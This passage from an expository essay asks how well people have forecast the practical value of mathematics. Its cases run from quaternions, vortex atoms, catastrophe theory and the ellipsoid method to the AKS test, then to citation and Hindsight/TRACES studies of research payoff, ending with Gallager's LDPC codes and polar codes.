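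(1 + i)(1 + k)/2 = (1 + i − j + k)/2.

Since cos 60° = 1/2, this is a single turn of 120° about the axis (1, −1, 1). The product in the opposite order is (1 + i + j + k)/2, a turn of 120° about (1, 1, 1). Turning a book in each order leaves it facing a different way.

Programmers can also store a rotation as a 3 × 3 matrix, which takes nine numbers instead of a quaternion's four. Combining two rotations takes 27 multiplications with matrices and 16 with quaternions. The choice between them matters more when an animator wants a smooth movement between two positions. Suppose an object makes a quarter turn. Averaging the starting and ending matrices entry by entry gives a 45° turn but also shrinks the object by 29 percent across its width. Averaging the two quaternions and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a 45° turn with no shrinking. Graphics programs then often convert the result into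 a matrix, because matrices are quicker for moving thousands of points at once.

Spacecraft engineers were using quaternions by the 1970s, and Ken Shoemake introduced them to computer animators in 1985, 142 years after Hamilton discovered them. ThatsMaths' *Admirably Appropriate* (2013) also lists robotics and theoretical mechanics among their uses. Hamilton was therefore right that quaternions would help with geometry and mechanics, but he had hoped for a general language for physics, and engineers instead got a very good tool for working with rotations. They might have managed without his discovery, because the French mathematician Olinde Rodrigues had published the half-angle rule for combining rotations three years earlier, in 1840.

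### Knots and vortex atoms

Kelvin was sceptical about quaternions but made a much bolder forecast himself. In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a vortex ring, a ring of whirling fluid, would last forever in a perfect fluid, one that has no friction and cannot be compressed. In January 1867 Tait showed Kelvin some smoke rings, which he made by hitting a cloth stretched over one end of a box with a hole in the other. The rings bounced off one another and quivered like rubber. Within a month Kelvin told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that atoms were vortex rings in a fluid that filled all space.

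In *On Vortex Atoms* (1867), Kelvin pointed out that a knotted vortex could never come undone, and he thought the variety of knots was "infinitely more than sufficient" to account for the chemical elements. Hot sodium gives off yellow light of two slightly different wavelengths, so he suggested that a sodium atom was two rings linked like a chain. He also expected the mathematics of two rings passing each other to become "the foundation of the proposed new kinetic theory of gases".

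The idea of vortex atoms appealed to British physicists for several years. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (Falconer, 2019) explains that Maxwell liked it because it required only matter and motion. Other theories of the atom needed a new force for each new fact. Tait said in 1871 that the theory, if correct, would let physicists thoroughly understand matter.

Tait then asked how many knots there are. He wrote in *On Knots* (1877) that if every knot were an element, there ought to be far more elements than the sixty or seventy that chemists knew, unless simple knots were scarce or most of them were unstable. He went round each knot, labelled every other crossing with a letter, and listed the orders in which the letters could come up again. For seven crossings he wrote out 579 arrangements by hand, reduced them to 87, and then looked for different arrangements that described the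 same knot. Modern tables contain only 14 knots with up to seven crossings, counting mirror images once and leaving out knots made by tying two simpler ones in the same string, so simple knots are scarce, as the theory needed.

The vortex theory of atoms had serious physical problems, however. Kelvin could not prove that even an unknotted vortex ring keeps its shape when disturbed, and around 1887 he concluded that it does not. Maxwell had pointed out in 1877 that an atom made of continuous fluid could vibrate in infinitely many ways. Each vibration would absorb energy, so warming a gas of such atoms by one degree would take unlimited heat. The theory also did not explain gravity. In 1896 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald calculated that the theory required a mercury atom to have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which disagreed with experiment.

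None of this quite ruled out the theory, because its supporters could always try thicker rings or a more complicated fluid. Kragh (2002) argues in *The Vortex Atom* that physicists abandoned it without refuting it, and that it was flexible enough to have explained almost any result. Tait told Kelvin in December 1883 that he was going to "smash" vortex atoms, and his later papers on knots don't mention them. Kelvin gave up the idea with "great regret". But as late as 1903 the American physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not".

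Some of Kelvin's mathematics was useful in other fields. While working on vortex atoms, he defined circulation, which measures how much a fluid flows around a closed loop, and proved that it stays constant in a perfect fluid as the loop moves with the fluid. In the early twentieth century, engineers used circulation to calculate the lift on an aircraft wing, and Vilhelm Bjerknes extended Kelvin's theorem to the atmosphere for his work on weather forecasting. Kelvin didn't foresee the use in aircraft. Silver's *Scottish Physics and Knot Theory's Odd Origins* lists the impossibility of heavier-than-air flying machines among Kelvin's regrettable pronouncements.

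Knot theory took about a century to find a use. Julia Collins writes in Rowlett's collection that people thought it useless for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so a subject once wrongly expected to be useful was later wrongly dismissed, without much change in its content. Biologists first found knots in circular DNA in 1976, according to the review *Molecular Knots*. These knots interfere when a cell copies or reads its DNA, and enzymes called topoisomerases remove them by cutting one or both strands, passing DNA through the gap and sealing it again.

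*Lifting the Curtain* (Sumners, 1995) describes how mathematicians worked out what a related group of enzymes does. These enzymes cut DNA at two places and rejoin the ends in a different way. Biologists could not watch this happen, so they gave an enzyme circles of DNA and looked at the knots and links that came out. The mathematical problem was to infer the path of the DNA inside the enzyme from these products.

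The method relies on tangles, pieces of a knot in which two strings pass through a ball with their four ends fixed on its surface. In 1970 John Conway showed that each tangle in a large family corresponds to a fraction, and that two of these tangles are the same exactly when their fractions are equal. For the enzyme Tn3 resolvase, the part of the DNA that stays fixed has the fraction −1/3, and each round of cutting and rejoining adds 1.

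| Rounds completed | Fraction | Shape after joining the loose ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/3 | Unknotted circle |
| 1 | 2/3 | Two linked rings |
| 2 | 5/3 | Figure-eight knot |
| 3 | 8/3 | Whitehead link (two rings, five crossings) |
| 4 | 11/3 | A knot with six crossings |

Biologists saw these shapes under the electron microscope. The products of the first two rounds leave four possible explanations, and the third round rules out three (Sumners, book version of *Lifting the Curtain*).

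This was a real but fairly modest use of knot theory in an applied science. Biologists had already proposed the correct structure for resolvase in 1985, and the mathematicians showed that no other structure in a broad class would fit. Drugs that act on topoisomerases, such as the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, are much more important in medicine, but chemists discovered the first drug in ciprofloxacin's family in 1962, before anyone had identified the enzyme it blocks. Biologists are still studying how topoisomerases recognise a tangle. *Type II topoisomerase substrate geometry revealed through combined experiment and computation* (Prajapati, Seol and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements of single molecules with simulations of their motion, and reports that two of these enzymes prefer DNA strands that cross at different angles.

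### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory is a more recent case, and its promoters made some of the broadest claims. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and published a book on it in 1972. Christopher Zeeman, at the University of Warwick, named the theory and did the most to publicise it. In this theory, a catastrophe is any sudden jump that follows from a gradual change, harmful or not.

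Suppose a system with state x settles wherever x³ − 3x = c, where c is a pressure that somebody can slowly change. When c is below −2, there is only one solution. Between −2 and 2 there are three, but the middle one is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop. As c rises from −3, x creeps upwards until it reaches −1, just as c reaches 2. The solution it was following then disappears, and x jumps from −1 to 2. If c now falls, x stays on the upper solution until c reaches −2, and only then drops from 1 to −2.

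Letting the 3 vary too gives the equation x³ + ax + b = 0, where a and b are the two controls (so b is −c in the example). Jumps occur on the curve 4a³ + 27b² = 0, which has a sharp point, or cusp. Thom's main theorem concerns systems that settle at a local minimum of some quantity, such as energy. If such a system has no more than four controls, typical jumps come in only seven basic forms, of which the cusp is the second simplest. The theorem is correct, and it is quite surprising because it holds however many other variables the system has.

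Zeeman thought that the theory could describe changes of form throughout nature. He and his colleagues used the cusp to model dogs that suddenly attack or flee, stock market crashes, disturbances in a prison and a government's decision to go to war. In the dog model, the two controls were rage and fear. A frightened dog that gradually becomes angrier may keep backing away and then attack without warning.

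In 1977 *Science* ran a news article on catastrophe theory with the headline "The Emperor Has No Clothes". That October the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published a long attack in *Nature* on the theory's applications. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined the theory's model of war and argued that the catastrophes in such models only restate the fact that sudden changes occur.

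This criticism is persuasive for the dog and the government. Nobody had shown that either of them minimises anything, so modellers had no reason to think Thom's theorem applied. Nobody had a scale for rage or fear either. Because the theorem allows the axes to be stretched and bent, a modeller can fit a cusp to almost any behaviour with a jump and a delay after the event. Without measurements, the model can't be used to predict when the jump will come, which is what a prison governor would want to know.

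Defenders replied quickly. Berry, a physicist who had used the theory in optics, defended it in a letter to *Nature*, *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). The theory works much better in optics because light follows paths on which the travel time is stationary, and travel time is the kind of quantity that Thom's theorem requires. The bright curve with a sharp point at the bottom of a sunlit coffee cup is a cusp. The theory also predicts that, as the wavelength gets shorter, the peak brightness grows as the cube root of 1/wavelength along the smooth part of such a curve and as the square root at the sharp point. Tim Poston and Ian Stewart drew heavily on physics and engineering for their 1978 textbook, which has chapters on subjects such as the stability of ships and the buckling of beams.

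Engineers may not have needed Thom's work for this. The cusp equation implies that a small flaw in certain structures reduces the load they can carry in proportion to the flaw's size to the power 2/3, so a flaw eight times as large causes four times the loss. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had derived this rule in 1945. The astronomer George Airy worked out the brightness of the simplest kind of bright curve formed by focused light in 1838, to explain rainbows. Thom's classification showed that these results were related and added the more complicated cases. Ecologists and climate scientists also study sudden jumps in lakes, forests and ice sheets, although much of the mathematics they use is older than catastrophe theory.

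The theory proved useful in physics and, to a lesser extent, in engineering. But the claims that made it famous were mostly about biology and society, and those largely turned out to be wrong.

### Linear programming and the ellipsoid method

Linear programming proved as important as people expected. It means choosing quantities to make a total as large or as small as possible, when the total and all the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. Suppose a workshop earns $30 on a table and $20 on a chair. A table takes two hours of carpentry and one of painting, a chair takes one hour of each, and the workshop has 100 hours for carpentry and 80 for painting. The permitted combinations of tables and chairs form a four-sided region on a graph, and one of its corners always gives the highest earnings. In this example, the best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which earns $1,800. Airlines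 and oil refineries solve problems like this with many thousands of quantities.

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 while working for the US Air Force. The method starts at one corner of the region of possible solutions and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. It was fast in practice, but nobody could prove that it always would be. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner of a squashed cube, which has more than 10¹⁵ corners when the problem has 50 quantities.

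In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different approach, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. *The New York Times* reported the proof on its front page on 7 November under the headline "A Soviet Discovery Rocks World of Mathematics", and suggested uses in oil refining, factory scheduling and secret codes. Some reports connected it with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but that is a different problem, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for it.

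The ellipsoid method closes in on a solution from outside.

1. Start with a ball (or in general an ellipsoid, a stretched ball) big enough to contain a solution.
2. Check whether its centre satisfies all the limits.
3. If the centre breaks one of them, cut the ellipsoid in half through the centre and discard the half where that limit fails.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and repeat.

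With many quantities, the new ellipsoid is only very slightly smaller than the old one. With n quantities, each step multiplies the volume by about e^(−1/(2n)), which for n = 1,000 is a reduction of 0.05 percent. Narrowing the search tenfold in every direction then requires reducing the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This takes about 4.6 million steps, each of which updates a table of a million numbers. The simplex method typically takes only a few times as many steps as there are limits.

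Khachiyan's guarantee was therefore valid but of little use to a refinery. The simplex method is very slow in the worst case, but that case rarely comes up. The basic ellipsoid method shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by the same factor at each step whether a problem is easy or hard, so it is almost always about as slow as its guarantee allows. Rounding errors were also a problem, because the ellipsoids can become extremely long and thin.

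Theorists gained much more from the ellipsoid method. It showed that linear programming can be solved in polynomial time. The method doesn't need a complete list of the constraints, only a way to find one that the centre of the current ellipsoid violates. In 1981 Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver used this to prove that several problems with enormous numbers of constraints can be solved in polynomial time. Researchers later found faster methods for some of these problems.

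In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, announced a polynomial-time method that he said was also fast in practice. It goes through the interior of the region instead of along its edge. A simple modern version adds a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary, and then gradually turns the penalty down. To find the largest x between 0 and 1, for example, one can maximise

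x + μ(log x + log(1 − x)).

The best x is 0.618 when μ = 1, 0.910 when μ = 0.1, and 0.990 when μ = 0.01. In a large problem, such a path approaches the best corner without visiting the others. Interior-point methods often need only a few dozen steps, even with many thousands of quantities, although each step takes a lot of calculation.

Karmarkar's announcement also made the front page of *The New York Times*. Many specialists were doubtful, partly because they remembered 1979. Another reason was that they could not reproduce the speeds Karmarkar reported, because Bell Laboratories did not release the details of its program. AT&T, which owned the laboratories, patented the method and sold a system based on it for millions of dollars. In 1986 Philip Gill and colleagues showed that the method was closely related to penalty methods from the 1960s, which most researchers had dropped. The Soviet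 mathematician Ilya Dikin had published a similar method in 1967, but it received little response.

Programmers soon replaced Karmarkar's version with better ones. The main commercial programs now offer both interior-point methods and much-improved versions of the simplex method, and which is faster depends on the problem. A forecaster who concluded from Khachiyan's case that polynomial guarantees don't matter would have been wrong five years later. Karmarkar's guarantee drew attention to a family of fast methods, although it did not make his method fast.

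### Testing for primes

A similar confusion arose in August 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, published the AKS test for prime numbers. It was the first test proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, to give the right answer in polynomial time for every input. The news led people to ask about internet security, but RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, and a test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors.

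Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's test for primes starts from the fact that, when (x + 1)ⁿ is expanded, the coefficients between the first and last are all divisible by n exactly when n is prime. For (x + 1)⁵ these coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which are all divisible by 5. For (x + 1)⁶ they are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6, and 15 is not divisible by 6. Checking every coefficient is impractical for a 300-digit number, because the expansion has about n terms. They proved that it is enough to check a much shorter version of the expansion, in which the exponents of x start again from 0 when they reach a certain limit, for a moderate number of brackets (x + 1), (x + 2) and so on.

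Cryptographic software didn't need this. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had already recommended a fast randomized test in the 1970s, and programs now commonly use a similar one, the Miller–Rabin test. Each round picks a number at random and does a calculation with it. A prime always passes, and any other odd number passes with a probability of at most 1/4. The chance that a non-prime passes 40 independent rounds is at most about 1 in 10²⁴, which is much smaller than the chance that the computer makes an error.

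A round of Miller–Rabin takes roughly d³ steps for a number with d binary digits, while the best proved bound for an improved version of AKS is roughly d⁶. For d = 1,024, the second figure is about a billion times larger, ignoring constant factors. Even mathematicians who want complete certainty usually use a method based on elliptic curves, which is much faster than AKS in practice, although nobody has proved that it always runs in polynomial time.

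Mathematicians were excited because the result answered a question they had asked for decades, by showing that a polynomial-time test could work without randomness. Their excitement was not about practical speed. Only people who misunderstood "polynomial time" expected the test to be fast on a real computer.

### What could forecasters have known?

Some of these mistakes would have been much easier to catch than others. A programmer could have compared the ellipsoid method with the simplex method in a few weeks, and researchers did so soon after the news broke. With AKS, comparing the exponents was enough to make any gain in speed look very unlikely. In both cases the forecaster needed to find out what people were already using and how well it worked on ordinary problems, which can't be learned from a theorem about the worst case.

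Catastrophe theory needed a different check, which was also possible at the time. Before accepting the model of the dog, someone could have asked what a dog minimises and how to measure its fear. A physicist can answer the equivalent questions for light or a steel beam. The check would have shown that the theory's best prospects were in fields that got less publicity, not that it was useless.

Kelvin's forecast was harder to judge because it depended on whether atoms were vortices. If they had been, chemists would very probably have needed a theory of knots. But however good the mathematics was, the chance that they would need it for this reason could be no greater than the chance that Kelvin was right about atoms. A physicist in 1867 who gave vortex atoms one chance in twenty should have given knots at most the same chance of explaining the elements. Mathematicians had no special ability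 to estimate how likely it was that atoms were vortices.

It was hard to predict when quaternions would be useful. The later demand came from spacecraft and computer graphics, and nobody in Hamilton's time could have estimated when engineers would build either.

It is tempting to give Kelvin some credit because biologists now use knot theory, but his forecast was about the elements, and it failed.

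## How often does mathematics reach practical use, and after how long?

Estimating how often mathematics finds a use requires counting the useful results in a large body of work that also includes useless ones. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this for science as a whole in *The Dual Frontier* (*Science*, 2017). They looked for chains of citations between 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million research papers from 1945 to 2013.

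### How citation distance works

A patent cites earlier patents and papers relevant to the invention, and a research paper cites earlier work on its subject. A paper's citation distance is the smallest number of citation links between it and a patent.

In an invented example, a patent on a radio receiver cites paper A, on decoding signals. A cites B, on error-correcting codes. B cites C, on curves in a finite number system, and C cites D, an older theorem in geometry. A is at distance 1, B at 2, C at 3 and D at 4. If a second patent cites paper E, which also cites D, then D moves to distance 2, because only the shortest chain counts. C stays at 3, because E does not cite it.

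A computer can do this for millions of papers by working outwards from the patents. It assigns distance 1 to every paper that a patent cites, then distance 2 to every remaining paper that a distance-1 paper cites, and so on until it finds no new papers. The papers left over have no link to any patent.

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 79.7 percent of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent, and that 61 percent of patents lead back to a research paper. Jones says in Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) that he had not expected the share of papers to be so high.

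### How far mathematics is from patents

Mathematics was the field farthest from patents, with a mean distance of 4.97 in the article and 4.92 in the supplement. These means cover only papers that connect to a patent. About 38 percent of papers in mathematics do, compared with 45 percent in applied mathematics and 96 percent in nanoscience.

The 38 percent for mathematics may not be directly comparable with the overall 79.7 percent, which leaves out papers that nobody has cited. Uncited papers cannot be part of a chain, so leaving them out raises the share. If 25 of every 100 mathematics papers had no citations and 38 of the 100 connected to a patent, the share would be 38 percent of all the papers but 51 percent of the cited ones. Mathematics would be well below the average either way, but the size of the gap depends on which papers are counted. Comparing fields with one another is safer,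 provided that the same rule applies to each.

The gap between mathematics and applied mathematics is only seven percentage points. That fits the earlier point that the label "applied" does not guarantee use, but the labels are crude because the Web of Science, the database that supplied the papers, assigns fields by journal rather than by the mathematician's aims. The 38 percent therefore isn't a figure for pure mathematics. Once mathematics finds a use, later work on it also tends to be classified under another field. For example, much of the number theory behind modern encryption appears in computer science journals.

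Different citation habits probably account for part of the gap between mathematics and nanoscience. Suppose that ten later papers cite each paper, with no overlap, and that patents cite one paper in every thousand at random. Any starting paper then leads to 10,000 papers at the fourth step, and patents will cite about ten of them. The starting paper is therefore almost certain to be within distance 5 of a patent, whatever its subject. If only three later papers cite each one, there are 81 papers at the fourth step, and the chance that a patent cites any of them is about 8 percent. Mathematicians tend to write short reference lists, and their papers receive few citations, so mathematics would look remote from patents even if engineers relied on it as much as on any other field.

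The same arithmetic makes a distant link weak evidence of influence. At distance 1, someone involved in a patent has at least noticed the paper. At distance 5, which is typical for mathematics papers that connect to a patent at all, the link may show little more than that citations connect the scientific literature densely.

Kellogg Insight also reports that papers cited directly by patents were four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their fields. Jones concludes that work close to application tends to matter most within science. This conflicts with Hardy's separation of real mathematics from useful mathematics, but the finding covers science in general, and patents directly cite few mathematics papers. Fame may also explain some of the effect, since patent lawyers are more likely to come across well-known papers.

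### How long the links take

When a patent cites a paper directly, the average delay between them is 6.7 years. At distance 6, the average is about 20 years. The delay for a typical connected mathematics paper, at distance 5, would therefore be a little less than 20 years if mathematics moved at the same pace as other fields. Mathematics may well be slower, because mathematicians often cite old papers.

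Jones says that discoveries "are paying off in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". Many links in the data do form within 20 years, but the data can't show how common very long delays are. The earliest papers date from 1945 and the latest patents from 2015, so no recorded delay can exceed 70 years. Euler, Hamilton and Radon all published too early to be included.

Counts that include recent papers underestimate both how often papers find a use and how long they take, because some of those papers will find a use only after the count. If two papers from 2005 lead to patents, one in 2010 and the other in 2040, a count made in 2015 would show that only half the papers led to a patent, with a delay of five years. The average delay for the two papers is 20 years.

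### What patents leave out

Patents are an especially poor record of how people use mathematics. US law does not allow patents on mathematical formulas as such, and in 1972 the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary form to another. Lawyers often get round this by describing a machine or process that uses the mathematics, as AT&T's did for Karmarkar's method. But programmers publish a great deal of mathematical software without patenting it. Engineers can also follow a technical standard, such as the one for fast modems, without reading or citing any of the research behind it.

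Secrecy hides other uses. GCHQ kept Cocks's encryption method out of journals and patents for 24 years. Banks and trading firms also have good reasons not to publish the mathematics they use.

Knowledge can also become so familiar that nobody cites it. *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick et al., 1965), a study for the US Defense Department, tried to trace parts of six weapons systems back to the research behind them. It found that the basic knowledge was often already in textbooks, and that the innovator "usually had absolutely no idea" which pieces he had used or who had discovered them. Tracing the research is probably even harder for mathematics, because theorems last so long. For example, a geneticist who works out how many people carry a disease doesn't need to cite Hardy's 1908 letter.

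Uses after 2015 are missing too, such as those by engineers who adopted lattice-based encryption because the US government published its first standard for it in 2024.

All these gaps make mathematics look less useful than it is, but false links make it look more useful. Patent applicants in the United States have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, whether or not they learned anything from it, and patent examiners add more citations. Researchers also cite papers for background, out of courtesy or to disagree with them. A scanner patent that cited Cormack's 1963 paper would put the paper at distance 1, although Hounsfield built the first clinical scanner without using it.

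Longer citation chains are even less reliable. If the citing work needed the cited work in half of all citations, and the citations were independent, the chance that this held for every link in a given five-link chain would be only 1 in 32.

The 38 percent figure could underestimate how much mathematics has had some influence on technology, and it almost certainly overestimates how much mathematics inventors needed. Models trained on patent citations have both problems.

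### Working backwards from weapons

Another way to measure the value of research is to trace the ideas in a finished product back to their sources. The US Defense Department tried this in the 1960s, after spending about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, naval mines and a cargo aircraft.

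For each system, a team of specialists looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used. They then traced each new feature back to "events", in which somebody had an idea and tested it. The teams described 710 events and classed about 9 percent as science and the rest as technology. They credited only about two events (0.3 percent) to undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

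Hindsight's time limit alone would have excluded much undirected research. The teams counted only work done after the Second World War and finished collecting data in July 1967. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapons system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The teams could not have counted a theorem proved in 1950 that engineers first used in 1970.

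The count also gives every event the same weight, so the transistor, which changed nearly every later weapon, counts no more than a modest improvement to a single torpedo.

Mathematics does appear among the important findings, however. The report picks out four groups of scientific events because so many systems relied on them, and one group led to Shannon's information theory and to filter theory, the mathematics of recovering a signal from noise. Most of the research in the four groups was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced. A count of undirected science leaves out work like this, even though some of it was quite abstract.

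The engineers had also learned older mathematics in their training. The report mentions the laws of Kepler and Newton and Maxwell's equations, and suggests that a major benefit of undirected research comes through what engineers learn as undergraduates. It warns against drawing conclusions about the value of the whole stock of knowledge, because it measured only recent additions.

### Working backwards from inventions

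The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had an interest in a different answer and commissioned a rival study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way to study reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

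TRACES had no 20-year limit and followed ferrites back to crystal chemistry in 1895 and some of the other work to the 1850s. About 70 percent of the events it found were non-mission research, which is done for knowledge, without special regard for its application. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The time window, the usual explanation for the difference between 0.3 percent and 70 percent, accounts for only part of it. TRACES reported that 70 percent of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation. Of 100 typical events, 70 are non-mission, and a study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of those. Even if it found all 30 of the other events, non-mission research would still make up 21 of 51, or about 41 percent, which is far above 0.3 percent.

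The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight's teams compared a weapon with an earlier one that did roughly the same job. The Minuteman II missile, for example, was an improved Minuteman I. Anything that both versions used, from calculus to the theory of electrons in solids, did not count as new. TRACES covered inventions such as the electron microscope, which had no close predecessor, so much more of the underlying science counted.

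The two studies also classified research differently. In Hindsight, undirected research meant mostly small projects by one or two people, outside any larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. In TRACES, non-mission research meant work done "without special regard for application", which can cover a lot of research, and each team classified the events for its own innovation without detailed common rules. Work that Hindsight called directed could easily have counted as non-mission in TRACES.

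A 2019 comparison of the two projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends Hindsight's shorter window. Hindsight's timelines contain fewer events the further back one goes beyond about five years before a system's development. If the window had excluded a lot of important work, one might expect the number to rise towards the cut-off. This argument is reasonable for research in general but less convincing for undirected research. Engineering events were so numerous that their decline would hide a small, earlier peak in undirected science, and TRACES found such a peak at 20 to 30 years.

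Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) later repeated Hindsight's approach in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* and got a similar result. They identified 134 important events in the development of a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. Most came late, in applied research or engineering. But they counted only improvements over the previous system. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century and counted the events since then, but they chose not to because that would have told the Army little about how to manage its own research.

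A short time window is sensible for an army, which needs to know what to do in the next ten years, but it would be a poor way to judge number theory. A funder who wants to know whether century-old mathematics was necessary needs a longer window, but will have trouble deciding how far back to look, since almost every machine depends on some calculus.

Neither study gives a base rate, even for science as a whole. Both started with successful products, so they measured what share of the useful work was undirected. A funder wants to know what share of the undirected work becomes useful, which can be very different. Suppose mathematicians prove 100,000 theorems without any use in mind, and engineers use 70 of them along with 30 results from directed research. Pure mathematics then supplies 70 percent of what the engineers use, but only 0.07 percent of the undirected theorems find a use. Bastress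 and colleagues acknowledged in 1965 that they had gathered no comparison sample of failed or unused research.

The studies roughly agree about the delay. TRACES implies a median of about 25 years between non-mission research and the innovation. Hindsight gives 20 years or more for some undirected research, and Ahmadpoor and Jones give about 20 years for their more distant links. Two or three decades is therefore a reasonable first guess for curiosity-driven science that reaches a use, but none of these figures is specific to mathematics. The delay can also exceed three decades, as it did for 30 percent of the non-mission events in TRACES.

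### Why the large economic figures don't help

Mathematicians who argue for funding often quote much larger numbers. In *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK* (2012), the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that such research supported 2.8 million British jobs and £208 billion of output in 2010, about 10 percent of all jobs and 16 percent of the economy. CMI, a French consultancy, estimated similar shares for France in 2015, at 9 percent of jobs and 15 percent of national income.

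Deloitte started with occupations rather than theorems, identifying jobs in which people do mathematical research or use tools derived from it, and then estimating what those people produce. They include scientists and engineers, as well as many people in finance and computing. The estimate measures how much work in the economy involves mathematical skill.

An actuary may rely every day on Bernoulli's law of large numbers, which is three centuries old. But the actuary's output also depends on computers, colleagues and customers, and the insurer would still sell some policies without advanced mathematics. The counterfactual value of the mathematics is the insurer's output minus what it could have produced without it. To find the value of new research, one would instead subtract what the insurer could have produced with only the older mathematics.

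Deloitte's figure for 2010 would have been almost the same if every mathematician in Britain had stopped proving theorems in 2009, but it would probably have risen if British companies had hired twice as many statisticians in 2010, even with no new theorems.

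## Why is practical value hard to see in advance?

Even someone who understood a theorem perfectly would have trouble predicting its use, because the use may depend on machines that nobody has built yet, or on one person happening to know both the theorem and the problem it solves. Forecasters also rarely find out whether they were right, and many have a reason to overstate or understate a result's value. Some wrong forecasts come from simple misunderstandings, such as assuming that a polynomial-time algorithm must be fast in practice, and a programmer can correct those within weeks.

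### Waiting for cheap hardware

In 1960 Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at MIT, introduced low-density parity-check codes, which repair messages damaged by noise. The sender adds extra binary digits so that certain groups of digits each contain an even number of 1s. If a group arrives with an odd number of 1s, it must contain an error. "Low-density" means that each group is small and each digit belongs to only a few groups.

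*Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962) gives an example with 20 digits, each in three groups of four. Digit 1 is in the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 5, 9, 13} and {1, 6, 12, 18}. If noise flips digit 1, all three groups have odd sums. Every other digit is in at most one of these groups, so the receiver can tell that digit 1 is wrong and flip it back.

When there may be several errors, the receiver works with probabilities. Suppose digit 1 has a 60 percent chance of being a 1, and each of the nine other digits in its groups has a 10 percent chance. In any one group, the chance that the other three digits contain an odd number of 1s is (1 − 0.8³)/2, or 24.4 percent. Digit 1 must be a 1 in that case and a 0 otherwise. Combining the evidence from all three groups with the original 60 percent lowers the chance that digit 1 is a 1 to about 5 percent. The receiver does this for every digit,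 then repeats the process with the improved probabilities. In an explainer from MIT News, the coding theorist David Forney compares the main danger to a rumour mill. If information returns to a digit through a short loop, the receiver can count it again as if it were new evidence, so Gallager designed the groups to make such loops unlikely.

The work per digit in each round does not grow with the length of the block. This matters because only long codes get close to the Shannon limit on reliable transmission. Comparing the received block with every valid one would be impossible in practice, since a code whose blocks each carry 1,000 message digits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid blocks.

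Even Gallager's shortcut required more computation than the electronics of the 1960s could handle. Sy (2025), in *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes*, adds that work on a rival type of code may have drawn attention away from Gallager's. Codex, a company that started in 1962 with codes by Gallager and James Massey, never seriously considered building this code of Gallager's. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, estimate that technology had become about a million times faster since 1971.

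But hardware explains only part of the delay. Costello and Forney find it easy to see why engineers ignored the codes in the 1960s and 1970s, but "not so easy to explain" why they kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s. In 1981 Michael Tanner pointed out that codes of this kind would suit large integrated circuits, and his paper was largely forgotten too. Interest revived only after 1993, when the French engineers Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux announced turbo codes, which also rely on repeated guessing. Researchers from physics and computer science then rediscovered Gallager's codes. MacKay and Neal (1996), in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, reported that Gallager's codes came almost as close to the limit as turbo codes. In later simulations with blocks of ten million digits, an improved version needed only about 1 percent more power than the theoretical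 minimum. By 2010 some mobile phones contained chips for decoding Gallager's codes, and 5G networks now use the codes for data. Since other people rediscovered them, 5G might well have used them even without Gallager's thesis.

Polar codes took much less time. Erdal Arıkan, an engineer at Bilkent University in Ankara, set them out in *Channel polarization*, which he posted in 2008 and published in 2009. His method turns many uses of one mediocre line into a mixture of very good and very bad lines. This is easiest to see on a line that erases half of all digits at random.

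1. To send two digits u and v, the sender transmits u + v (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then v.
2. To work out u, the receiver needs both transmissions, and both arrive 25 percent of the time.
3. Once the receiver knows u, either transmission is enough to give v, and at least one arrives 75 percent of the time.
4. Doing the same again with pairs of these improved and worsened connections gives four digits with chances of about 6, 44, 56 and 94 percent. A third round gives eight digits, with chances from 0.4 to 99.6 percent.

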